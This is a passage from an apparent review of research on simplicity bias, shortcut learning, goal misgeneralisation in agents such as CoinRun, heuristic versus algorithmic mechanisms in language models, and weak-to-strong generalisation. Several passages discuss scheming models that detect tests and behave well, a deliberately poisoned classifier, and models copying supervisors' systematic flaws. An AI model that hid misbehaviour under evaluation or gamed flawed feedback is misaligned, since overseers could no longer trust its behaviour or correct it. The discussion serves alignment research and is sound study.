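A preference for the simpler cue is more worrying if it persists when that cue is less reliable. To test this, Shah and colleagues made artificial data with 50 features. Each of 49 features could separate the two classes perfectly, but this took six cut-offs because the classes alternated in seven bands. The last feature needed only one cut-off and gave the right answer 95% of the time. Networks trained without this simple feature got almost every new example right. Networks trained with it scored 94% to 95% and ignored all the banded features, even after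 the researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings.

This result does not fit easily with the idea that networks behave like ideal compressors. In the artificial data, the simple feature gives no information about the label of one example in ten. Each of those needs one bit of correction, or about 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. An ideal compressor would stay with the simple feature only if a banded rule took more than 4,000 extra bits to describe, and the study did not measure this difference. Alternatively, gradient descent may have stalled before finding a better rule. The networks had memorised most of the exceptions in their training data, which left little loss to drive further learning.

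### Two remedies that did not work

Developers often improve accuracy by training several networks separately and combining their answers in an ensemble. This helps when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on artificial data whose simple feature predicted the correct label only 75% of the time. Every network relied on that feature and got the same examples wrong, so combining three, five or ten of them left accuracy at 75%. When all the features were equally simple, different networks relied on different ones, and ensembles of ten improved accuracy by about 20%. The researchers did not test ensembles on the digit-and-vehicle images.

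Adversarial training is meant to protect networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause an error. Developers make such changes to the training images and train the network to classify them correctly anyway. On the digit-and-vehicle images, this raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. A likely reason is that a zero still looks different from a one after small changes to its pixels. The networks could therefore resist the attacks by learning to recognize digits more reliably, without learning anything about vehicles.

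Both remedies left the simple rule consistent with the training labels. Neither added images in which the digit gave the wrong answer.

### Reliable cues and easy ones

The digit experiment shows that networks prefer some cues to others, but "simple" may not be the best word for the cues they prefer. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied the two independently and compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The comparison matters because it is sensible to use both features when neither is perfectly predictive.

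In one experiment, the intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, were much less biased toward the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using some approximations.

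They then made images containing a coloured square and a coloured circle. The square's colour predicted the class more reliably than the circle's, but when the circle was larger, a standard image network gave its colour too much weight. A rule about the circle's colour takes the same number of words to state whatever the circle's size, so the preference doesn't follow description length in any ordinary language. It might follow a measure based on how quickly a network learns the rule.

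In a more natural test using Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues had the bird match the label 99% of the time and varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the birds larger, blanking out patches of the background or removing its colour all raised accuracy on these pictures. So developers who know about a shortcut can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on it by making it harder to see, even if they can't collect pictures that contradict it.

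Availability and predictivity are harder to separate once a network has started to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut predicted the label better. A developer who measures availability in a trained network may therefore also be measuring predictivity.

### Changing the strength of the bias

If simplicity bias causes shortcuts, weakening it might reduce them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) weakened it by changing the activation function, the curve that determines how strongly each unit in a network responds to its input. The standard choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used a search procedure to find a new curve for each task, keeping whichever shape performed best on examples the network had not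 trained on.

The search found almost nothing better than ReLU for classifying ordinary images. It did find better activation functions for many tabular datasets, such as records with dates and categories, where a small change in the input can require a very different answer. Networks that used them computed more complex functions. The best strength of the simplicity bias also depended on how the researchers framed the task. A weaker bias helped when a network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, although the images were the same.

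Teney and colleagues also returned to images that join digits and objects, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digits, so its accuracy was at chance when only the objects predicted the label. Replacing ReLU with an activation function designed for the objects made the network rely more on them. Shah and colleagues had found no such effect with four common activation functions on their artificial data, so the function's unusual shape seems to matter. But the search for this function needed images in which the object predicted the label and the digit did not, so the researchers had to know which cue they wanted. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on digits.

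Chang and colleagues adjusted the simplicity bias in pretrained versions of CLIP, then trained each version further on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In one version, strengthening the bias raised accuracy on a shifted set of photographs from 90.2% to 92.3%, but lowered accuracy under one adversarial attack from 41.2% to 26.6%. A milder increase in the bias worked better for wildlife photographs, which contain more fine detail.

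Shah and colleagues conjectured that simplicity bias makes networks vulnerable both to attacks and to distribution shift. The CLIP results support this for most of the attacks that Chang and colleagues tried, but not for distribution shift, probably because nobody had planted a shortcut that stopped working in the new photographs. A coarse cue can be the most reliable one after a shift that mostly changes fine detail, but it fails if the cue no longer predicts the label.

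Simplicity bias may also do harm when a model doesn't learn a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even with equal amounts of data for each group, a model can do worse on a group that is more complex for that model. In this case the model is closer to approximating the target, since it learns the easy part better than the rest.

### The agent that ran past the coin

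Shortcuts can cause a different kind of harm in a system that acts. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Moving and stationary obstacles lie between them, and touching one ends the level. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

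In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only pixels and received a reward of 10 for each coin. It learned to get through the levels reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

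In the training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the agent's inductive bias determined which one it learned. Langosco and colleagues think going right was easier to learn. The coin is small, and an agent that runs right doesn't need to recognise it.

To check how completely the agent ignored the coin, the researchers calculated how often it would have missed an invisible one, since running right sometimes leads through the coin by accident. The trained agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, so it may also have learned a weak attraction to the coin.

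Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But a separate part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. A developer who had inspected these estimates to find the agent's goal would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

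The same study found similar failures in other games:

| Game | What earned a reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | the cheese could be anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | reaching a yellow diagonal line | the maze held a red line and a yellow gem | usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
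| Keys and chests | opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | there were twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, keys were useful only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy, but the test had twice as many as the agent needed. The agent kept collecting keys when they no longer helped, and it sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

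### Whether the agent has a goal

An agent that earns little reward may have the wrong goal or may simply be incompetent. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour, that it is pursuing some goal or that it is reacting in fixed ways to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and the goal-based explanation predicts its behaviour better.

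They tried this definition on scripted paths through a small grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's former location, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that it came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The method requires too much computation in complicated environments, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun agent.

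The definition covers only behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have no representation of a goal, only a habit of moving right and ways of avoiding obstacles, much like the tidying agent in Turner's account. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't show that the agent searches for actions that serve an internal goal. CoinRun is therefore evidence that a simple rule can direct skilled behaviour to the wrong place, but not that training produces hidden goals.

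### Why both sides can use the result

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to argue that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its developers specify the right one perfectly, since the CoinRun agent was rewarded if and only if it got the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the usual ways of improving generalisation could make such failures worse. If an agent plans with a model of how the world works and a mistaken estimate of what earns reward, a better model of the world would make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

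CoinRun also looks like a small example of Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, but it did not test the two equally. The researchers moved the coin, which the goal depended on, and left the obstacles and the game's physics unchanged. If they had reversed gravity and left the coin in place, the agent's skills would probably have failed instead.

Langosco and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they varied the training levels. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Running right still earned the reward in the other 98%, but the agent learned to find the coin because that earned more reward overall than always going right.

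This fits the two-part code, in which the number of examples where the rules disagree matters more than their share of the data. It also suggests that the preference for going right was not very strong. If the simpler rule had been as hard to train away as the simple feature in Shah and colleagues' artificial data, a few thousand levels might have changed nothing.

### How much variety is enough

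The original levels varied enough in layout and obstacles to teach the agent to play well, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Varying the coin's position helped because only that distinguished the two rules. The researchers knew this because they had designed the test.

The variation in training may not need to cover every situation the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, including in places where it had never seen one. This is encouraging for developers who can produce a mild version of a situation but not an extreme one.

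The maze agent needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region at the top right and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner was already an imperfect guide to the cheese. Results from these two games don't show how much variety developers need in general.

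Developers may be able to make rare levels count for more by changing the training objective. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels maximises the average reward. If only one level in 10,000 separates the coin from the end wall, an agent that fails all of those levels loses only 0.01% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on the levels that separate it from the wall, however rare those levels are.

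The study proves that an agent can come close to the best average reward and still pursue the wrong goal, but not if it comes close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, training methods that search for high-regret levels were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The approach also depends on a level generator that can produce levels that expose the wrong goal. If every level it can make has the coin at the right-hand end, the agent that runs right has no regret to reduce.

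Another approach is to continue training the agent in new situations. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after further training, without reward information, on levels where the coin was elsewhere. This would help developers who can observe a new situation but can't specify the right behaviour in it. They would still need to let the agent learn from such situations before its mistakes matter.

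### What these experiments leave open

In all the experiments with planted rival features, the researchers chose the rival. This is partly unavoidable. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that features have no general and rigorous definition, and that they are easier to identify in partly artificial images. But pairing digits with vehicles guarantees a large difference in difficulty. The results show what networks do when such a rival exists, but not how often real training data contain one or how large the difference usually is.

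The networks were also small by current standards. Each CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Experiments by Hermann and colleagues suggest that deeper networks can be more biased towards shortcuts, but a large model may also have enough capacity to learn both rules and switch between them. The behaviour of a small network doesn't show whether either would happen in a larger one.

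Most of these networks started from random parameters, whereas developers fine-tune language models that have already learned a great deal. The CoinRun agent started with no concept of a coin and had no way to take an instruction to collect one. A pretrained model could interpret that instruction, which might make the intended rule much easier to learn. Shah and colleagues tested a simple head start by initializing networks with a mix of random parameters and parameters from a network that already used the banded features. If at least half of the mix was random, the network learned to use only the simple feature. With less randomness, it still relied somewhat on the banded features, but much less than before. Even a network with no random part began to use the simple feature as well.

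Broad pretraining could work differently, because the Shah networks had trained on only one kind of artificial data. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs still gave too much weight to the background in Waterbirds. This suggests that pretraining doesn't remove the preference in image classifiers. Unlike language models, however, those classifiers couldn't be given a written description of the task.

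None of the competing rules planted in these experiments involved deception. A classifier that reads digits, or an agent that runs to the right, fails visibly as soon as someone moves the cue it relies on. A scheming model would detect the test and behave well. The experiments therefore can't show whether simplicity bias removes the mechanisms needed for scheming, because these networks had no use for them and probably couldn't have developed them.

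## What trained networks contain: heuristics or algorithms

Experiments with planted cues can show which rule a network follows, but not how the network computes it. Two networks may give the same answers even though one carries out a general procedure that is right for every input and the other adds up hundreds of rules of thumb that each cover some inputs. Researchers have found clear examples of both in small and medium-sized networks by examining their internals. The difference matters for safety because a network needs fairly general mechanisms to carry out a long-range plan, and because a single procedure is easier to check than a large collection of rules.

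### Tracing a computation

The usual method is activation patching. When a network processes an input, each of its parts produces numbers, called activations, that later parts use. Researchers run the network on one input and save its activations. They then run it on a second input, but replace one part's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the answer to the first input, that part affects the answer.

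Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method to study how language models do simple arithmetic. For example, they gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =", replaced the activations of one part with those from "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. They repeated this for every part of the model to identify a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task.

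To test the circuit, they fixed every component outside it at that component's average activation, so the rest of the model carried no information about the particular sum. In Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, the circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. They used only sums the model normally got right.

A linear probe is a weaker tool. It is a simple formula that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the answer to a sum, from a network's activations. If the predictions are accurate, the network contains that information but may not use it.

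### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few parts of the model copy the two numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and the second half of the model's layers computes the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough to produce it. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. It helps with 226 − 68 and would help equally with 300 − 130. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

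The network outputs the correct answer because many such rules favour it at once. As a simplified example, suppose one rule favours whole numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A third rule that favours numbers between 140 and 165 would put 158 ahead.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern. They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. It did not fall further partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several patterns relevant to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, another language model, doing this to 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to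 zero.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no earlier method. The heuristics already accounted for most of the accuracy of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and the model developed the final set gradually.

The boundary between a "bag of heuristics" and an algorithm is not sharp. Rules about ranges and remainders could together give the exact answer to every sum if each rule responded whenever it applied. In Llama3-8B, the rules sometimes respond too weakly or not at all. On average, more neurons were relevant to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less.

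The result may also depend on how the models process numbers. All the models in the study treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to apply the digit-by-digit method that children learn. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

### Comparing quantities with units

Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m? Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, put questions like this to language models and gave a formal definition of a heuristic. Let g be the rule that always picks the larger quantity, and let f be a rule based on simple cues. Then f is a heuristic if there is at least one pair of quantities for which

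f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂)

This sets a high standard for an algorithm, since a cue-based rule that fails on one pair in a billion still counts as a heuristic.

The correct rule for comparing two quantities adds the difference between the logarithms of their numbers to the difference between the logarithms of their unit sizes. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2. The total, or margin, is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger. A cruder rule uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger. Here the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, so the answer depends on which cue has more weight.

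The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Sasaki and colleagues then tested which information best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

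| Information used to predict the model's preference | Variation explained, all comparisons | Variation explained, close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| the exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The crude cues predict the model's preferences better than the correct rule does, especially where the model makes most of its mistakes. Because the mistakes are mostly in near-ties, the model's overall behaviour approximates the target, even though it seems to rely on heuristics.

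Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations, replacing the parts that represented the difference in numbers and the difference in units with their values from another question, one at a time. The model's answer usually changed as expected, and more reliably than when they replaced representations of the two converted lengths. This is good evidence that the model handles numbers and units separately, but weaker evidence that it combines them crudely, because the researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences, which is the correct rule.

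A simple account can therefore predict a model's outputs without describing its mechanism. A tide table, for example, predicts the water level in a harbour but does not explain what moves the water. Sasaki and colleagues say that their account does not uniquely identify how the models compare quantities.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts how planets move has learned the law that governs their motion. They trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

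Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already used something like this law should have needed few examples to learn the new task. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

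In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three left out distance. The formulas mean little, because the program returns its best fit even when no simple law exists. But the same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a comparison model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities.

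They found a similar gap in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was its training task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) later traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions so that the transformers would learn to cope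 with their own small errors.

What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but recovered the force less well. With only two, the probes recovered the force better than the orbit. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of transformer Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

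A network that has not learned Newton's law may still have a coherent method. Fitting an ellipse is a sound way to predict an undisturbed orbit, and the transformers given more past positions predicted more accurately. The method would fail for a planet orbiting two suns, whose path need not be an ellipse. But the evidence for ellipse fitting comes from probes and from new networks trained on simpler data, so it does not show that the original network used this method.

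### An exact method for clock arithmetic

The clearest example of a learned algorithm comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the numbers 0 to 112, with 0 following 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

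The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, using the angle's sine and cosine, and combines the angles of a and b with standard trigonometric identities. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the size of the angle for each step around the clock. The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

A single step size does not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For one of the step sizes the network uses, an answer that is off by eight can score 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five step sizes. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by eight would score about 1.4.

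Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's computation. Removing the five step sizes, or frequencies, reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also lowered its loss on new sums. These results are much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a formula that only fits the outputs.

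They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost them. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in the last stage. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, the memorised solution interferes with the general one. A network can therefore contain two mechanisms at once, and its behaviour on new inputs can change completely while its training accuracy stays at 100%.

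The last stage depended on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking a network's parameters, and networks trained without it or something similar did not grok. Memorising about 3,800 answers takes roughly 26,000 bits, while the general method is the same length however many sums are in the training set. Here weight decay removed the solution that needed more stored detail, even though it shrinks parameters and does not directly limit the number of bits.

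### Why some networks find the algorithm

The network that learned modular addition trained only on that task and saw nearly a third of all possible cases thousands of times. Sums are a tiny part of a language model's training data. Once heuristics get most of them right, an exact method would lower the overall loss very little, which might not justify its extra complexity. Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that models may continue to rely too heavily on simple strategies that they learn early.

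Even on modular addition, small changes to the task or training can alter the result. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking weakened as the number of inputs rose from two to five. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that different training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

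The training objective also affects whether a network learns a heuristic or the target rule. A network that learns to turn statements into questions might adopt the heuristic of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. That works for "The dog can swim", but turns "The dog that is barking can swim" into "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe two studies of this task in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of their work on language models and linguistics. In the earlier study, networks learned a heuristic based on word order. In the later one, a different training objective led language models to learn the structural rule from the same training data.

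Making models larger has not had a comparable effect in these studies. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3, and Sasaki and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. In simplified experiments on how networks learn which coordinates are close together, Liu and colleagues found that using fewer bins helped a great deal, while larger internal representations barely helped and the benefit of adding data eventually shrank.

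These results are for models that answer immediately. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at some answers from a four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. It often converted the units correctly before comparing them, although on easy questions it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger. A model can therefore follow an exact method in its written reasoning even if it uses heuristics to produce each step.

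A model may also use heuristics for one task and something more structured for another. Futrell and Mahowald argue that today's language models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", citing evidence from probes and interventions that the models represent grammatical structure. This is compatible with the findings on arithmetic, so classifying a whole model as heuristic or algorithmic would be a mistake.

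### Whether bad behaviour costs complexity

Analyzing a network's internals reveals one mechanism at a time. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead try to measure the complexity of a whole network without knowing how it works. Belrose also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments for scheming.

One method estimates the volume of parameter space in which networks behave almost identically to a trained network. It starts from the trained network's parameters and moves in many random directions, each time stopping when the outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small, fixed amount. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability of getting such a network by choosing parameters at random was one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion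 bits.

Scherlis and Belrose used this measure to test whether bad behaviour makes a network more complex. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to its training objective that favoured poor performance on a separate set of pictures. Both fitted the ordinary training data. After training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume, so it was more complex by this measure. The difference appeared even when they compared outputs only on ordinary training pictures, where the two networks behaved alike.

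This result supports the hope that bad structure makes a network more complex. But the poisoned network also did worse on new pictures in general, whereas a schemer would do well on ordinary tests and misbehave only when it detected an opportunity, which might take far fewer extra bits. The experiment also shows that training can produce the more complex network if the objective rewards it.

For much of training, the poisoned network occupied a larger volume than the normal network, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new pictures became much worse. A developer who measured a suspicious model too early in training, or without a normal model to compare it with, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

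The estimates are also far too rough to settle the argument about scheming. Random directions usually miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so the method tends to underestimate the volume, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know by how much. Single measurements can differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, while the 30 extra bits needed for concealment in the worked example on scheming amount to only about nine. Scherlis and Belrose hope such methods will eventually help detect scheming, but they have not tested this.

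### What this means for plans and for audits

A model whose behaviour comes from a collection of heuristics is less likely to carry out a long-range plan against its developers. Such a plan requires the model to pursue the same goal in many different situations, including rare opportunities that look unlike anything in its training. Most of the neurons that do arithmetic respond to simple patterns that are common in sums, but their combined answer is still sometimes wrong. A plan built from similar rules would probably fail or be detected.

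This is reassuring only if the model's planning consists of heuristics. None of these studies examined planning, and learned search may be more compact than heuristics when a task involves too many situations to cover separately. A model that writes out its reasoning could also use its notes to track a goal and correct its mistakes, much as the model that converted units did not have to compare them in one step.

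Heuristics also make a model harder to audit. With modular addition, researchers can use one formula to check the method for all 12,769 sums. For ordinary arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues had to examine 3,200 neurons for each of four operations, and they still could not classify 9% of them. The number of rules that applied to a sum did not predict whether the model would get it right. If a model used a similar collection of rules to decide which requests were dangerous, developers could verify many of the rules individually and still not know what the model would do when rules conflicted.

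Some of these failures become predictable once researchers know the cues. For example, anyone who has read the study of quantities can write difficult questions by pairing nearly equal quantities in which the larger number has the smaller unit. The researchers could find that pattern because every question had a correct answer. A similar pattern would be much harder to find in a model's judgements about honesty or harm, where people may disagree about the right answer and nobody can write down the exact rule.

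## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Pretraining changes which rules are simple for a language model, because by the time it is fine-tuned it has already learned concepts from human writing, such as honest advice, bad advice, satire and fraud. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour just by making one of these concepts more active. A rule is therefore simple for the model if a small change to what it already knows will produce it, even if the rule would take many pages to write out.

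People who expect models to already have a concept of human values hope this will make the intended behaviour easy to learn. But a model trained on thousands of crime stories also has a concept of a villain, which could make bad behaviour easy to learn too. Researchers have tested both possibilities by fine-tuning models on flawed data. Some of the models ended up better than their data, and others ended up much worse.

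### A student that outperformed its teacher

The best-known hopeful result comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise an AI system that is better than they are at the task. They used a small language model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers:

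performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copies its teacher exactly recovers none of it.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
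|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The worst result was on the task closest to alignment, since developers train chatbots to produce answers that such a predictor rates highly.

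Burns and colleagues suspect that students do well when the task is already "salient" to them, because the labels then only have to indicate which existing ability to use. Several findings support this. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to do so. Training the student on chatbot conversations first, without showing it which answers people preferred, raised the recovered share on the preference task by roughly 10% to 20%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained on correct answers were right 72% of the time before this fine-tuning and 78% after it, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers.

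Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed, helped much more. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When EleutherAI, a research group, compared several changes to the plain method, only this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

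### Why the student does not copy every mistake

A student trained on unlimited labels would eventually fit its teacher's mistakes too. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even within the student's first pass through the training data. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a similar pattern mathematically in much simpler networks. When data are abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but they observe that training for too long can undo the gain.

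Reproducing the mistakes lowers the student's loss but requires a more complex rule. The added complexity depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose a teacher gets 1,000 of 10,000 labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, listing them takes about 4,700 bits, which is as much as an ideal compressor would save by knowing them, so learning them gains nothing. If a 500-bit rule such as "the teacher prefers the longer answer" predicts every mistake, learning it saves about 4,200 bits overall. A preference for short descriptions can therefore filter out random mistakes, but it makes the student more likely to copy systematic ones.

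People make systematic mistakes, and a model trained on their labels may learn to copy them. Burns and colleagues, who trained student models on labels from smaller models, point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, whereas their students had no special practice in predicting a smaller model. Copying the supervisor may therefore be much easier when the supervisor is human, which is known as the human simulator problem. Their students had probably also seen many of the tasks during pretraining, at least indirectly. To address this, they ran a small test on image models, in which a student that had never seen a label during pretraining still did much better than its teacher.

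The good results may not carry over to new situations either. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the plain method often leaves the student worse than its teachers after a distribution shift. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also lists other explanations for the student's success: it has more capacity, stronger penalties restrain it, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The experiment shows that a strong model can correct flawed labels, but it doesn't isolate a preference for simplicity as the cause.

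### Feedback that is wrong in a consistent way

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that if feedback comes close enough to what developers want, the simplest behaviour that fits it may be the intended one. They cite weak-to-strong generalisation in support, but expect the conjecture to fail when the feedback has a simple, consistent flaw, such as rewarding agreement with the user.

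Their experiments mainly test a remedy for such flaws. Each training prompt begins with a description of whoever is judging the answer, and when the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal judge that never appeared in training. Each experiment also includes ordinary fine-tuning on the same flawed feedback, and these runs are a small test of the conjecture.

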